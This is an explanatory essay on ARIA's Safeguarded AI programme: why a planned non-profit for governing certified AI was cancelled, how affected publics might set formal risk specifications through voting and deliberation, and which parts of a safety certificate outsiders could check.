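- The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK. ARIA excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to host the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security.
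- It needed a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing its AI served "humanity and society at large".
- It had to find outside funding worth at least 20% of ARIA's award, or £3.6 million.
- It needed world-class cybersecurity, and the freedom to form partnerships with companies and governments if, and only if, they served the mission.

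Although companies were excluded, a leading AI company could still set up an affiliated non-profit that shared its brand and received its money and licences, provided the two had separate boards and legal structures. ARIA had a practical reason to allow this, since those companies have the computing power and many of the best researchers. But a non-profit that depends on its parent's models and computers may struggle to refuse its parent anything important. ARIA evidently saw this risk, because it asked applicants how they would get enough computing power and money without compromising their governance.

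Outside funding could also have helped or harmed the board's independence. ARIA wanted the organisation to be able to survive without ARIA, which would make it less dependent on the British state. But a single donor giving £3.6 million on top of ARIA's £18 million would have supplied a sixth of the organisation's income, and perhaps far more after ARIA's funding ended in 2027.

The board's mission had become vaguer since 2024. The requirement that expected benefits substantially exceed the risks is difficult to apply, but a decision can fail it, whereas a board could describe almost any decision it sincerely believed in as serving humanity.

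### What ARIA left to the applicants

ARIA left most of the governance open and admitted that it did not know which structure would be most robust. The final call for applications from Dalrymple's programme, in June 2025, allowed up to 40 pages for organisational questions and 10 for technical ones. That ratio is unusual for a research grant and suggests that ARIA took governance seriously.

ARIA asked how the organisation would choose and replace board members, and what would motivate them to do their duty. It also asked how features such as non-profit status could be made as hard to change as possible, and how the organisation would keep its inventions tied to its mission through restructurings, spin-offs and exclusive licences. Without such protection, a non-profit could keep its charter and board but sell a spin-off company the exclusive right to its best tool for producing certificates,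 leaving the board with no control over how that tool was used.

In its nine sets of questions, ARIA did not ask who would represent the people living with certified systems, or how an outsider could challenge a decision to release one. It did ask how the organisation would remain "an asset to the UK", and about working with countries whose citizens are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, Britain's security vetting for foreign researchers in sensitive fields. The exemption covers American and EU citizens but not Chinese citizens. An organisation meant to serve all of humanity would therefore have had one host government and, most likely, partners from friendly countries.

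One advantage of leaving the design to applicants was that competing teams might think of arrangements ARIA had not. ARIA kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plan with the others. It allowed but did not require applicants to publish their answers, so the competition could end without the public learning how any team would have chosen its board.

The questions barely addressed the problems with the organisation's planned role in the programme's checking software. Under the schedule, it would have approved the software's requirements in May 2026 and taken over its maintenance in the late summer of 2027. The same body would then have developed the methods for producing certified systems, decided who could use them, and maintained the software that everyone else used to check the certificates. Because that software was to be open source, a suspicious user could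 have kept an independent copy, but most users would probably have relied on the official version.

The other problem was that application teams were due to deliver their finished products or pilots at the end of 2027, just as the programme ended. The organisation would have faced many of its hardest decisions about licensing and release after ARIA had made its last payment. ARIA therefore had to write any guarantees it wanted about those decisions into the organisation's rules beforehand.

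### Why ARIA cancelled it

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA expected to announce its choice by December. Instead, on 28 November, it published an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple said there would be no award. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same trend. He now thought that many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", so paying a dedicated team to work on them seemed much less valuable.

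By Dalrymple's account, four people took part in the decision. He told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team. The technology officer asked whether they could simply stop. Dalrymple agreed quickly, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call. Dalrymple remembered this happening "so close to applications closing", which means ARIA may have made the decision weeks before it published the interview.

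The difficulty of the requirements may have contributed. A new team would have needed excellent machine-learning researchers, first-rate security, an original form of governance and £3.6 million from other sources, all within a few months. But Dalrymple did not give this as a reason, and ARIA had warned from the start that it might fund nobody.

His stated reason concerned the research, but the approval arrangements ended along with it. This makes sense if the organisation's board mattered only because the organisation would have had dangerous capabilities that others lacked. Once AI companies have similar capabilities, restricting access to a British version protects hardly anyone. Dalrymple's programme later made this argument more bluntly, saying that progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

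ARIA probably made the right decision about public money when it cancelled. But faster progress also makes it more urgent for somebody accountable to decide what to release, and ARIA had no replacement for the body it gave up.

The episode is therefore strong evidence against controlling certified AI by controlling the tools that make it, which works only while the tools are scarce. It is much weaker evidence against a law that requires a certificate before an AI system may run a grid or a hospital. Such a law can work even if every company can produce certificates, because the regulator controls access to the grid, an authority ARIA never had.

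### The turn to open tools and resilience

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director and confirmed in her May 2026 thesis that the £18 million had moved to the open-source toolkit. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, so that critical systems can withstand attack.

Dalrymple's favourite early example was a formally verified firewall, a filter for network traffic with a proof that it works as specified. Power grids, water systems and radar once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. About a decade earlier, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown that formally verified software could be made meaningfully secure. Dalrymple hoped that AI would make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

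ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, although it let existing projects finish. It put £22 million, equal to more than a third of the programme's total budget, into eight cybersecurity projects. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and transport as the tools mature.

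This work raises fewer questions about power than the original plan did, because organisations can protect themselves without a gatekeeper. Because the toolkit is published openly, no board can favour one user over another. But people will not all benefit equally, because few can afford to train a leading model on the toolkit. Dalrymple expects leading AI companies to train their next models on it, which he sees as a good thing because those models would be better at proving things with it.

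Ammann still asks which institutions could sustain "accountability, auditability, contestability and ultimately legitimacy" once these technologies are in use. Under the heading of stewardship, she worries that institutions may adopt AI in ways that close the channels people now use to keep those institutions roughly aligned with their interests. She would consider the deliberation strand a success if specifications came "defensibly close" to what affected publics would endorse on reflection, and if the institutions using those specifications were accountable enough to act on them.

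These questions are better than the ones ARIA put to applicants in 2025, because they cover the affected public as well as the board. But they are still research questions. Ammann's thesis no longer assigns any go/no-go decisions to the deliberation strand, and it does not create another body to make them.

### How legitimate would the organisation have been?

The organisation would have had a better claim to authority than a team that appoints itself to carry out a pivotal act. Parliament created ARIA, a government department sponsors it, and ARIA would have chosen the winner in an open competition. But the claim weakens with distance from Parliament, because ARIA's programme directors lead the selection of projects, with advice from expert reviewers, and the winning team's own rules would have determined who appointed later boards. Parliament gave ARIA authority to fund research, but did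 not ask it, or a charity it funded, to decide how much risk grid customers should bear.

ARIA did not say what would make the board "diverse". A physicist, an economist and a lawyer from three countries would be diverse in profession and nationality, but might have little in common with a family whose heating depends on a certified controller. The deliberation teams could have helped the board understand what people wanted, but the board could have ignored them unless its bylaws said otherwise.

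Outsiders would have found the organisation's decisions hard to contest. The secrecy of its technical work was sensible, but it would have hidden much of the evidence behind those decisions. ARIA wanted a robust internal process for reviewing releases, but a resident or a rejected applicant would also have needed safeguards such as published reasons and a right of appeal.

ARIA asked for the organisation to have a mission that nobody could easily change, inventions that nobody could take away, and income that did not depend on ARIA. These protections would help a good board resist a greedy company or an interfering minister, but they would also make it harder for anyone to take away a bad board's authority. A court or charity regulator could step in if board members broke the organisation's rules, but probably not if they followed the rules and misjudged risks.

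ARIA never created the organisation, so nobody knows how its board would have treated a profitable application with a doubtful specification. The stakeholders' approval step was easy to drop because it existed only in a planning document, which the programme could revise at any time. To make such a commitment last, a programme would have to put it into a funding contract, an organisation's constitution or a statute, preferably before the technical work begins.

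### Who decides now

The decisions that ARIA wanted one organisation to make are now spread among several groups, most of which would have had some part in them anyway.

| Decision | Under the 2025 plan | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing AI that can find proofs and train certified controllers | The non-profit's board | Each company that develops such AI, within the law |
| Publishing the tools for modelling and checking | Open by default | Open by default |
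| Maintaining those tools after 2027 | The non-profit | Unsettled |
| Choosing which applications to fund | ARIA | ARIA |
| Writing the specification for a funded project | The application team, perhaps using methods from the deliberation strand | The project team |
| Putting a certified system into use | The system's owner and any regulator, after the non-profit had licensed the tools | The system's owner and any regulator |

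The first row matters most because an AI company that releases a model capable of writing proofs also releases much of what ARIA once wanted to keep in a secure facility, without needing approval from ARIA or its stakeholders. ARIA excluded for-profit companies from the £18 million award because it doubted their governance, then cancelled the award because such companies were developing the same abilities without it.

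ARIA keeps some influence through its grants. Teams that apply to the current cybersecurity call from Dalrymple's former programme must state which attacks they are defending against and what they assume. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then tries to break each system they have verified. This technical scrutiny may well catch a specification that omits an important kind of attack. But the separate team only reports what it finds, and whoever owns the device, network or power station still decides whether to install the software.

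## Whether the people affected can set a formal specification

The objection that certified deployment concentrates power would be much weaker if the people who live with an AI system set its specification. This doesn't appear to have happened yet with a formal specification. But companies and researchers have asked thousands of people how AI should behave, and theorists have worked on most of the steps for turning opinions into a formula.

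The organisers of such a process have to choose participants, inform them, and find out how much risk they would accept. They then have to combine the answers, translate the result into logic, and check that participants still recognise it.

### Who takes part and what they learn

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes a democratic process as one that takes in a question and a population and produces a decision. Whoever writes the question therefore limits what the population can decide. For example, a panel asked how often a grid controller may cause a power cut can set a number but cannot reject the controller.

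*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public first decide whether to use AI for the task at all. It also suggests that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group's preferences get. Someone still has to appoint the council, and an elected legislature is probably the best candidate because its authority does not depend on the process it is setting up.

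Most organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, which captures common opinions well but can miss rare needs. Suppose 2,000 of the grid's 10 million customers depend on a ventilator at home. A random panel of 1,000 customers would have an 82% chance of including none of them, although they have more to lose from a power cut than other customers. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups qualify.

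Participants also need time to learn, since few people have had to say how reliable a power grid should be. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford measures the effect of learning by comparing participants with a control group. For a deliberation on Colorado's AI law, it recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The national sample is large enough to show a moderate shift in opinion, but the Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large shift would be detectable among the people the law covers.

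### Drawing a risk curve

Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation often use a societal risk curve instead of a single cap, and Dalrymple's call for deliberation projects asked how to elicit one from the public for AI. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An AI system passes if its own curve stays below the permitted one at every point.

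A simple permitted curve has the formula

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

*C* is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* controls how much rarer larger accidents must be. Here are two curves with *C* set at 1 in 1,000 per year.

| Accidents that kill at least | Permitted yearly frequency if a = 1 | Permitted yearly frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
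| 10 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

In a region of 10 million people, a system at the first limit would kill about 0.017 people a year on average, and a system at the second about 0.0016. The two curves are the same for the smallest accidents, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how much people dread large ones.

Governments disagree about this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. A long-standing Dutch guide value for plants that handle dangerous substances used the second curve in the table, which gives 1 in 2.5 million for the same accident. The comparison is a little unfair, because British operators must also reduce risks below the limit where they reasonably can, and Dutch authorities could exceed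 their guide value if they justified it. Even so, a 500-fold gap between two neighbouring democracies suggests that expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

A citizens' panel could set such a curve by answering two questions. If it allowed a fatal accident once in 1,000 years and an accident with 100 deaths once in a million years, the exponent a would have to be 1.5, and the formula would give every other point. Engineers could then write the curve into a specification as one inequality for each value of N. This makes the risk curve the part of a specification that the public could most easily write itself. But the curve only counts deaths, so other harms, such as a family spending two days without heating, would need a separate curve, perhaps measured in household-hours.

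AI developers have shown little interest in asking the public or regulators what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% on this point because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted either.

### Three groups and one risk cap

Suppose three groups of equal size have to agree on one cap for the yearly risk of a serious accident. Each group scores three possible caps on a scale of 0 to 10. Groups A and B want cheap electricity, while group C lives beside the equipment.

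| Cap | A | B | C | Total | Product of gains if no agreement is worth 0 to everyone | Product of gains if no agreement is worth 5 to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | C refuses |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 5 |

The loosest cap wins a majority vote because A and B both like it best. It also wins, by 19 to 17, when the ratings are added up, but this assumes that a point from A means the same as a point from C. If C's points counted double because C bears the danger, the loosest cap would come last, with 19 points against 22 for each of the other two.

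Doubling C's points changes nothing under Nash bargaining, which selects the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over having no agreement. If no agreement is worth 0 to everyone, the result is the middle cap. If no agreement is worth 5 to C, the middle cap gives C no gain, and the result is the strictest cap. The result switches when the value of no agreement to C reaches about 4.9.

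Allowing a lottery between caps would make the jump smaller but not reverse it. The best lottery would change from one with about a 90% chance of the middle cap and a 10% chance of the loosest to one with a 60% chance of the middle cap and a 40% chance of the strictest.

Whoever sets the default therefore shapes the result, even if nobody's opinion about risk changes. If today's human operators will stay in place when the talks fail, C may be fairly content with that outcome and can hold out for a strict cap. But if the government has already closed the old control room, everybody will face blackouts when the talks fail, and C loses most of its bargaining power.

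### What voting theory says can go wrong

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who train AI on human ratings are already running a kind of election without having chosen its rules. Developers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, to learn what each rule does. But by Arrow's theorem, no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking satisfies a short list of modest conditions in every case. By a related theorem, any rule other than dictatorship that can choose among three or more options will sometimes reward people for misstating their rankings.

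These theorems are less of a problem for choosing a risk cap than for most questions, because caps lie on a line from loose to strict. If everyone has a favourite cap and likes others less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote, and nobody gains by lying about their favourite. In the three-group case, however, the median favourite is the loosest cap, which gives C nothing, so a rule that is hard to manipulate can still ignore a minority.

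Specifications with several clauses are harder to set by vote, because each clause can win a majority even when no controller can satisfy them all. Suppose a controller can satisfy any two of these clauses but not all three: no district goes without power for more than two hours, bills do not rise, and the old gas plant stays closed. If three equal groups of voters each want a different pair, every clause wins two-thirds of the vote. The public has then adopted a specification for which no certificate can be found.

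Participants could vote on complete packages that engineers have shown to be feasible. This solves the problem, but it lets engineers choose the options on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues stress the related danger that adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins under some voting rules.

### A veto in proportion to size

Of the six teams in ARIA's deliberation strand, the one working on "aggregating safety preferences" has produced the most relevant mathematics. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options, if any, deserve collective consent, and leave the final choice among them for later. Each participant ranks the options and marks which ones they find acceptable.

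They give three grounds for withholding consent. An option may have too little support, it may come at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option may exist. The rule they favour, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, combines the first two. A group whose members all reject an option can block it if

|S| / s > 1 − b

where |S| is the number of people in the group, s is the number of people who accept the option, and b is the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it.

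Suppose A, B and C each accept any cap they rated 5 or higher. C rejects the loosest cap and prefers both of the others, so b is 2/3. One group rejects the loosest cap and two accept it, so |S|/s is 1/2. This is more than 1/3, so C can block that cap. A and B together can block the strictest cap, so only the middle cap remains.

The rule also works if C exaggerates. If C claims that the middle cap is unacceptable too, it still prefers only one of the three caps to the middle one, so the veto fails because 1/2 is not more than 2/3. Under Nash bargaining, C could have won the strictest cap by overstating how content it would be without a deal.

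The organisers can still influence the outcome by choosing which options to list. If they add caps of 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 that A and B would accept, C prefers only two of the five options to the 1-in-1,000 cap. Its veto then fails, because 1/2 is less than 3/5. A further filter from Dong and colleagues compares the surviving options in pairs and would remove the 1-in-1,000 cap again. But no filter can add a cap that the organisers left off the list.

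Dong and colleagues tested the rules on existing data, including surveys about political elections, kidney allocation and self-driving cars. In 37 of 60 kidney cases, simple majority approval accepted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block, while the Approval-Weighted Veto Core never did. The tests assume that people answered honestly, and the researchers leave open how well the rules would work if people did not. The options were candidates, patients and chatbot answers, not safety specifications.

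### From a sentence to a formula

Once a panel has agreed on something, someone has to write it in a language that a verifier can use. *Signal Temporal Logic* is one such language, which engineers use for statements about quantities that change over time. Suppose a panel agrees that "when a district loses power, it should get it back quickly". An engineer might write, with time in minutes:

always[0, 525600] ( off → eventually[0, 120] on )

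This means that whenever the district is without power during the year, power must return within 120 minutes. The panel never mentioned 120 minutes, and it did not say whether a district counts as "off" when one street loses power or only when every street does. Worse, a controller could satisfy the formula by supplying power for one minute every two hours. Replacing "on" with "always[0, 1440] on" would prevent this by requiring the power to stay on for a day after it returns.

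*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) notes that written requirements routinely leave out thresholds and triggering conditions, and that the people who wrote them would correct these gaps at once if they saw the consequences. It therefore has AI systems revise their translations in response to feedback, and tests this on 500 requirements, all written by experts. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which uses AI to draft formulas in explicit steps, observes that engineers and domain experts have traditionally done the translation by hand.

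AI translation could remove much of the need for a specialist, but the panel still has to check the result by judging cases. Organisers could show each member 20 short histories of the grid, ten that the specification allows and ten that it forbids, and ask which are acceptable. Someone who guessed would match the specification on at least 15 histories only about 2% of the time. Low scores across the panel would mean that the formula does not match what its members agreed. A history with one minute of power every two hours would expose the mistake, but only if a person or an AI system looking for problem cases included it.

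### What the public experiments have produced

In the best-known experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write an alternative to the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses to train its chatbots. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and contributed 1,127 statements of their own, which moderators cut to 275.

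Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. This method favours statements that both groups find acceptable. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.18. If 65% of each group agrees, the score is 0.42, even though overall support is about 65% in both cases.

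This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of each camp strongly opposes a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

The researchers also made several decisions that participants could not overrule. They kept enough statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which set the passing score at 0.72, or about 85% agreement in both groups. They dropped the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give the model the means to do it. These choices were defensible, and Huang and colleagues were unusually open about them.

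They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It is less clear whether it obeyed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. A certificate that the model follows the principles would therefore be valuable, if someone could state them formally.

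OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international study. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

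Researchers and AI systems turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants, and that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. The second limitation matters for safety specifications because setting them requires deciding what to give up for a lower risk.

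*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same study, comes closest to something a machine can check. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. For each criterion it satisfies, an answer earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating and a single rater. Using the square root would make it count four times as much, and the data can't be used to determine which is right.

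Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people and new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on about three-quarters of comparisons. No score could have matched everyone, because people disagree. Still, the criteria are ordinary sentences such as "do not imply that people who are less well off are lazy", and applying them takes judgement that a proof checker does not have.

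In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to act as a mediator for small groups in Britain. Members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted several statements for the group. Members then ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, which the model revised. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views within a group also tended to move closer together, and results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population.

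A mediator like this could help a grid panel find wording that ventilator users and factory owners both accept. But because it writes well, people may endorse a statement for being clear and diplomatic, and diplomatic statements often win agreement by leaving vague what a formal specification has to define. The mediator's owner could also bias the drafts. The Carnegie Endowment recommends open-source public platforms so that deliberative bodies rely less on private vendors. It also recommends third-party safety standards and staff who understand AI.

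*Habermolt* (2026) takes automation further, with a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent people. This could bring in many more people, and some would welcome it. In surveys reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. But if an agent accepts a risk curve, that is weak evidence that the person it represents would accept it. When a decision may endanger people's lives, agents are better suited to finding objections that the human participants should hear.

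### What the other funded projects have published

Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation has the project most relevant to whether people can write a specification. According to its *Adoption* page, the foundation designs and coordinates "deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications" for advanced AI. The page mentions no completed specification. It also describes separate work for the programme on building democratic accountability into AI organisations.

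Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead a project on better formal models of society. Both co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. It proposes "thick models of value", which would represent lasting values separately from passing preferences. The paper is a research agenda for building such models, and none is yet ready for a verifier to use.

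The Centre for Future Generations received funding to study how AI could help govern research organisations. Its wider programme on advanced AI has since moved to another organisation, Arq, as the centre announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The funded study has not produced a public specification either, though that was never its main purpose.

The call did not require teams to produce a finished specification. Dalrymple listed four kinds of useful output: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision procedures, and philosophical or strategic insights. The voting rules of Dong and colleagues are a result by that standard. The projects started only in 2025, and they still lack a trial in which ordinary people start with a question about risk and finish with a formula they recognise.

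### Are preferences the right starting point?

All these methods for combining opinions assume that people's preferences are worth combining. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) objects that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. People often form preferences on the spot, and a ranking omits the reasons behind it. Some values are also hard to compare on a single scale. A resident who rates a strict cap 10 may be afraid, be thinking of a neighbour, or believe that nobody has the right to impose the risk, and the rating doesn't show which.

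Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate standards that suit the AI system's role, much as societies have standards for doctors and judges. For a grid controller, the panel would ask what a good grid operator owes each customer. It might conclude that a good operator never cuts a hospital's power to save money.

A formal specification can contain an absolute rule, such as one that forbids cutting power to a hospital while any factory in the same district still has it. People can set this rule without deciding how many factories a hospital is worth, whereas training on human ratings reduces everything to a score. Standards such as "treat every district fairly" are much harder to formalize, because applying them takes human judgement, which a verifier lacks.

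A defender of voting can also reply that negotiation does not always end in agreement. The residents of group C and the customers in groups A and B may understand each other's reasons perfectly and still want different caps. Then a voting rule, a bargaining rule or whoever has the most power will decide the cap. The critique is a good reason to deliberate first and to keep some matters out of the vote, but a rule is still needed for the disagreements that remain.

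### How much power participants had

Ovadya and colleagues rate public processes on a six-level scale of how much power an authority has handed over. The right-hand column applies their scale to the grid.

| Level | What the public process does | Example for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The approving body sets the risk curve alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority | A panel recommends a curve, and the approving body does as it likes |
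| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel's curve applies unless engineers show that no controller can meet it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's curve applies if it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | Any change to the definition of harm triggers a new panel |
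| 5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part | Citizens' bodies control the triggers and the choice of panels |

They place Collective Constitutional AI at about level 1. Anthropic used the public constitution for a research model and later adopted one clause for a model it released. OpenAI's study belongs at the same level, since its internal reviewers made the final decisions. Participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues chose their group's statement, but no government or company had agreed to act on it. None of these experiments gave the public binding power over an AI system, and all produced text in ordinary language.

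Companies can hand over more power. Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board of Meta, Facebook's owner, at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which bind the company. The board shows that a company can bind itself to another body's decisions, but because it is not designed to represent the public, it does not show that a company will bind itself to decisions by its users.

They also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding decision from a badly informed or unrepresentative panel can be worse than none. It would be sensible to try level 2 with a risk curve for one regional grid. The panel would have a narrow question to answer, the approving body could publish its grounds for a veto in advance, and engineers could test whether any controller meets the curve before 10 million people depend on it.

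## What outsiders can check, and what remains a matter of judgement

A panel that sets a risk curve for its grid also needs to know whether the controller keeps to it. Supporters of certified deployment, including Dalrymple and colleagues, say a certificate would let people check this with very little trust in the developer or the approving body. But residents can rely on a certificate only if five things hold, and different people could check each one.

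| Link | Question | Who could realistically check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Does every step follow? | Anyone with a computer and a proof checker |
| Proof checker | Does it accept only valid proofs? | Independent programmers and logicians |
| World model | Does the real grid behave as the model predicts? | Engineers and other specialists with the operator's data |
| Specification | Does the rule forbid what people want it to forbid? | The people affected, if they can understand its terms or judge example cases |
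| Match | Is the certified controller the one that is running? | Inspectors with access to the hardware, or people who trust the chips inside it |

### The proof and its checker

The proof is the easiest part to check, because rival governments could each write their own short checker. Suppose three teams work independently, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of writing a checker that accepts a particular false proof. The chance that all three checkers accept it is one in a million. That chance would be higher if the checkers shared a mistake, such as an error in the definition of the proof language.

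Outsiders also need to know what type of guarantee they are checking. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and think strong guarantees need at least level 8. At level 9, the developer has a firm upper limit on the probability of failure. At level 6, it has a procedure that would cover every possible input only if it ran forever. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains the difference. A developer with a firm limit can promise that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating, while a developer with the weaker guarantee can only report that the calculation currently gives 1%, and the calculation may not yet have reached some type of failure. Both can count as guaranteed-safe AI under the 2024 definition, so a resident who is told only that a system is "certified" doesn't know which guarantee it has.

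For the largest systems, Ammann expects AI to train neural networks as certificates. A checker must confirm that the network's scores obey the required conditions in every possible state of the grid. Outsiders could repeat this check, but they would probably need much more complicated software than an ordinary proof checker. In her 2026 thesis, she also expects trust to rest more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving.

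### The world model and its error rate

Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The ranking also gives a rough idea of what outsiders could examine.

| Level | World model | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Only the AI system's behaviour |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, but not the reasons for them |
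| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect | Whether it takes established scientific models seriously enough |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Every assumption |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Every assumption and its derivation |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No model to examine |

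Developers can mix these levels. A grid model might use audited equations for the power lines and a black-box simulator for customer demand. Engineers could check the equations against a textbook, but they could check the simulator only by comparing its forecasts with actual demand.

Even experts who can read the whole model must judge ε, the chance that it is wrong at each step, because the assurance over *n* steps is only (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 10,000 steps in about a week. For each error rate, the table shows the assurance over that week and how long an error-free record must be to support that rate with 95% confidence.

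| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Assurance over 10,000 steps | Error-free record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 570 years |

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves only 37% assurance after a week. The proof then no longer rules out harm, though this doesn't mean the controller has a 63% chance of hurting someone, since many model errors would be harmless. Meeting the 1-in-10,000 limit in Dalrymple's example specification would require an error rate of about 1 in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take 570 years of records, which no grid has. Old records may also be misleading, because a powerful AI system creates conditions that nobody has recorded.

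The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If one hidden flaw makes the model wrong either at every step or at none, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 99.99% assurance over the week. If the model is never wrong at more than one step that week, an error could be certain, which would reduce the assurance to zero. Experts therefore have to judge how errors cluster as well as how common they are, and neither can be established by proof.

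Monitoring can raise the assurance over the week from 37% to about 99% if software compares the grid with the model's predictions and switches to a safe backup in time for 99% of errors. But somebody must then judge whether the software would switch in time that often.

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered certain bugs, but not the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

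Dickson thought the threats people fear most would be even harder to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argued, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation, and mapping a millionth of one human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

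Ammann replied that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even though it cannot give the exact temperature. For viruses, scientists could check whether any viral protein might help the virus enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggested in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board could list safe sequences. It would then be enough to prove that a DNA synthesiser makes only the sequences on that list.

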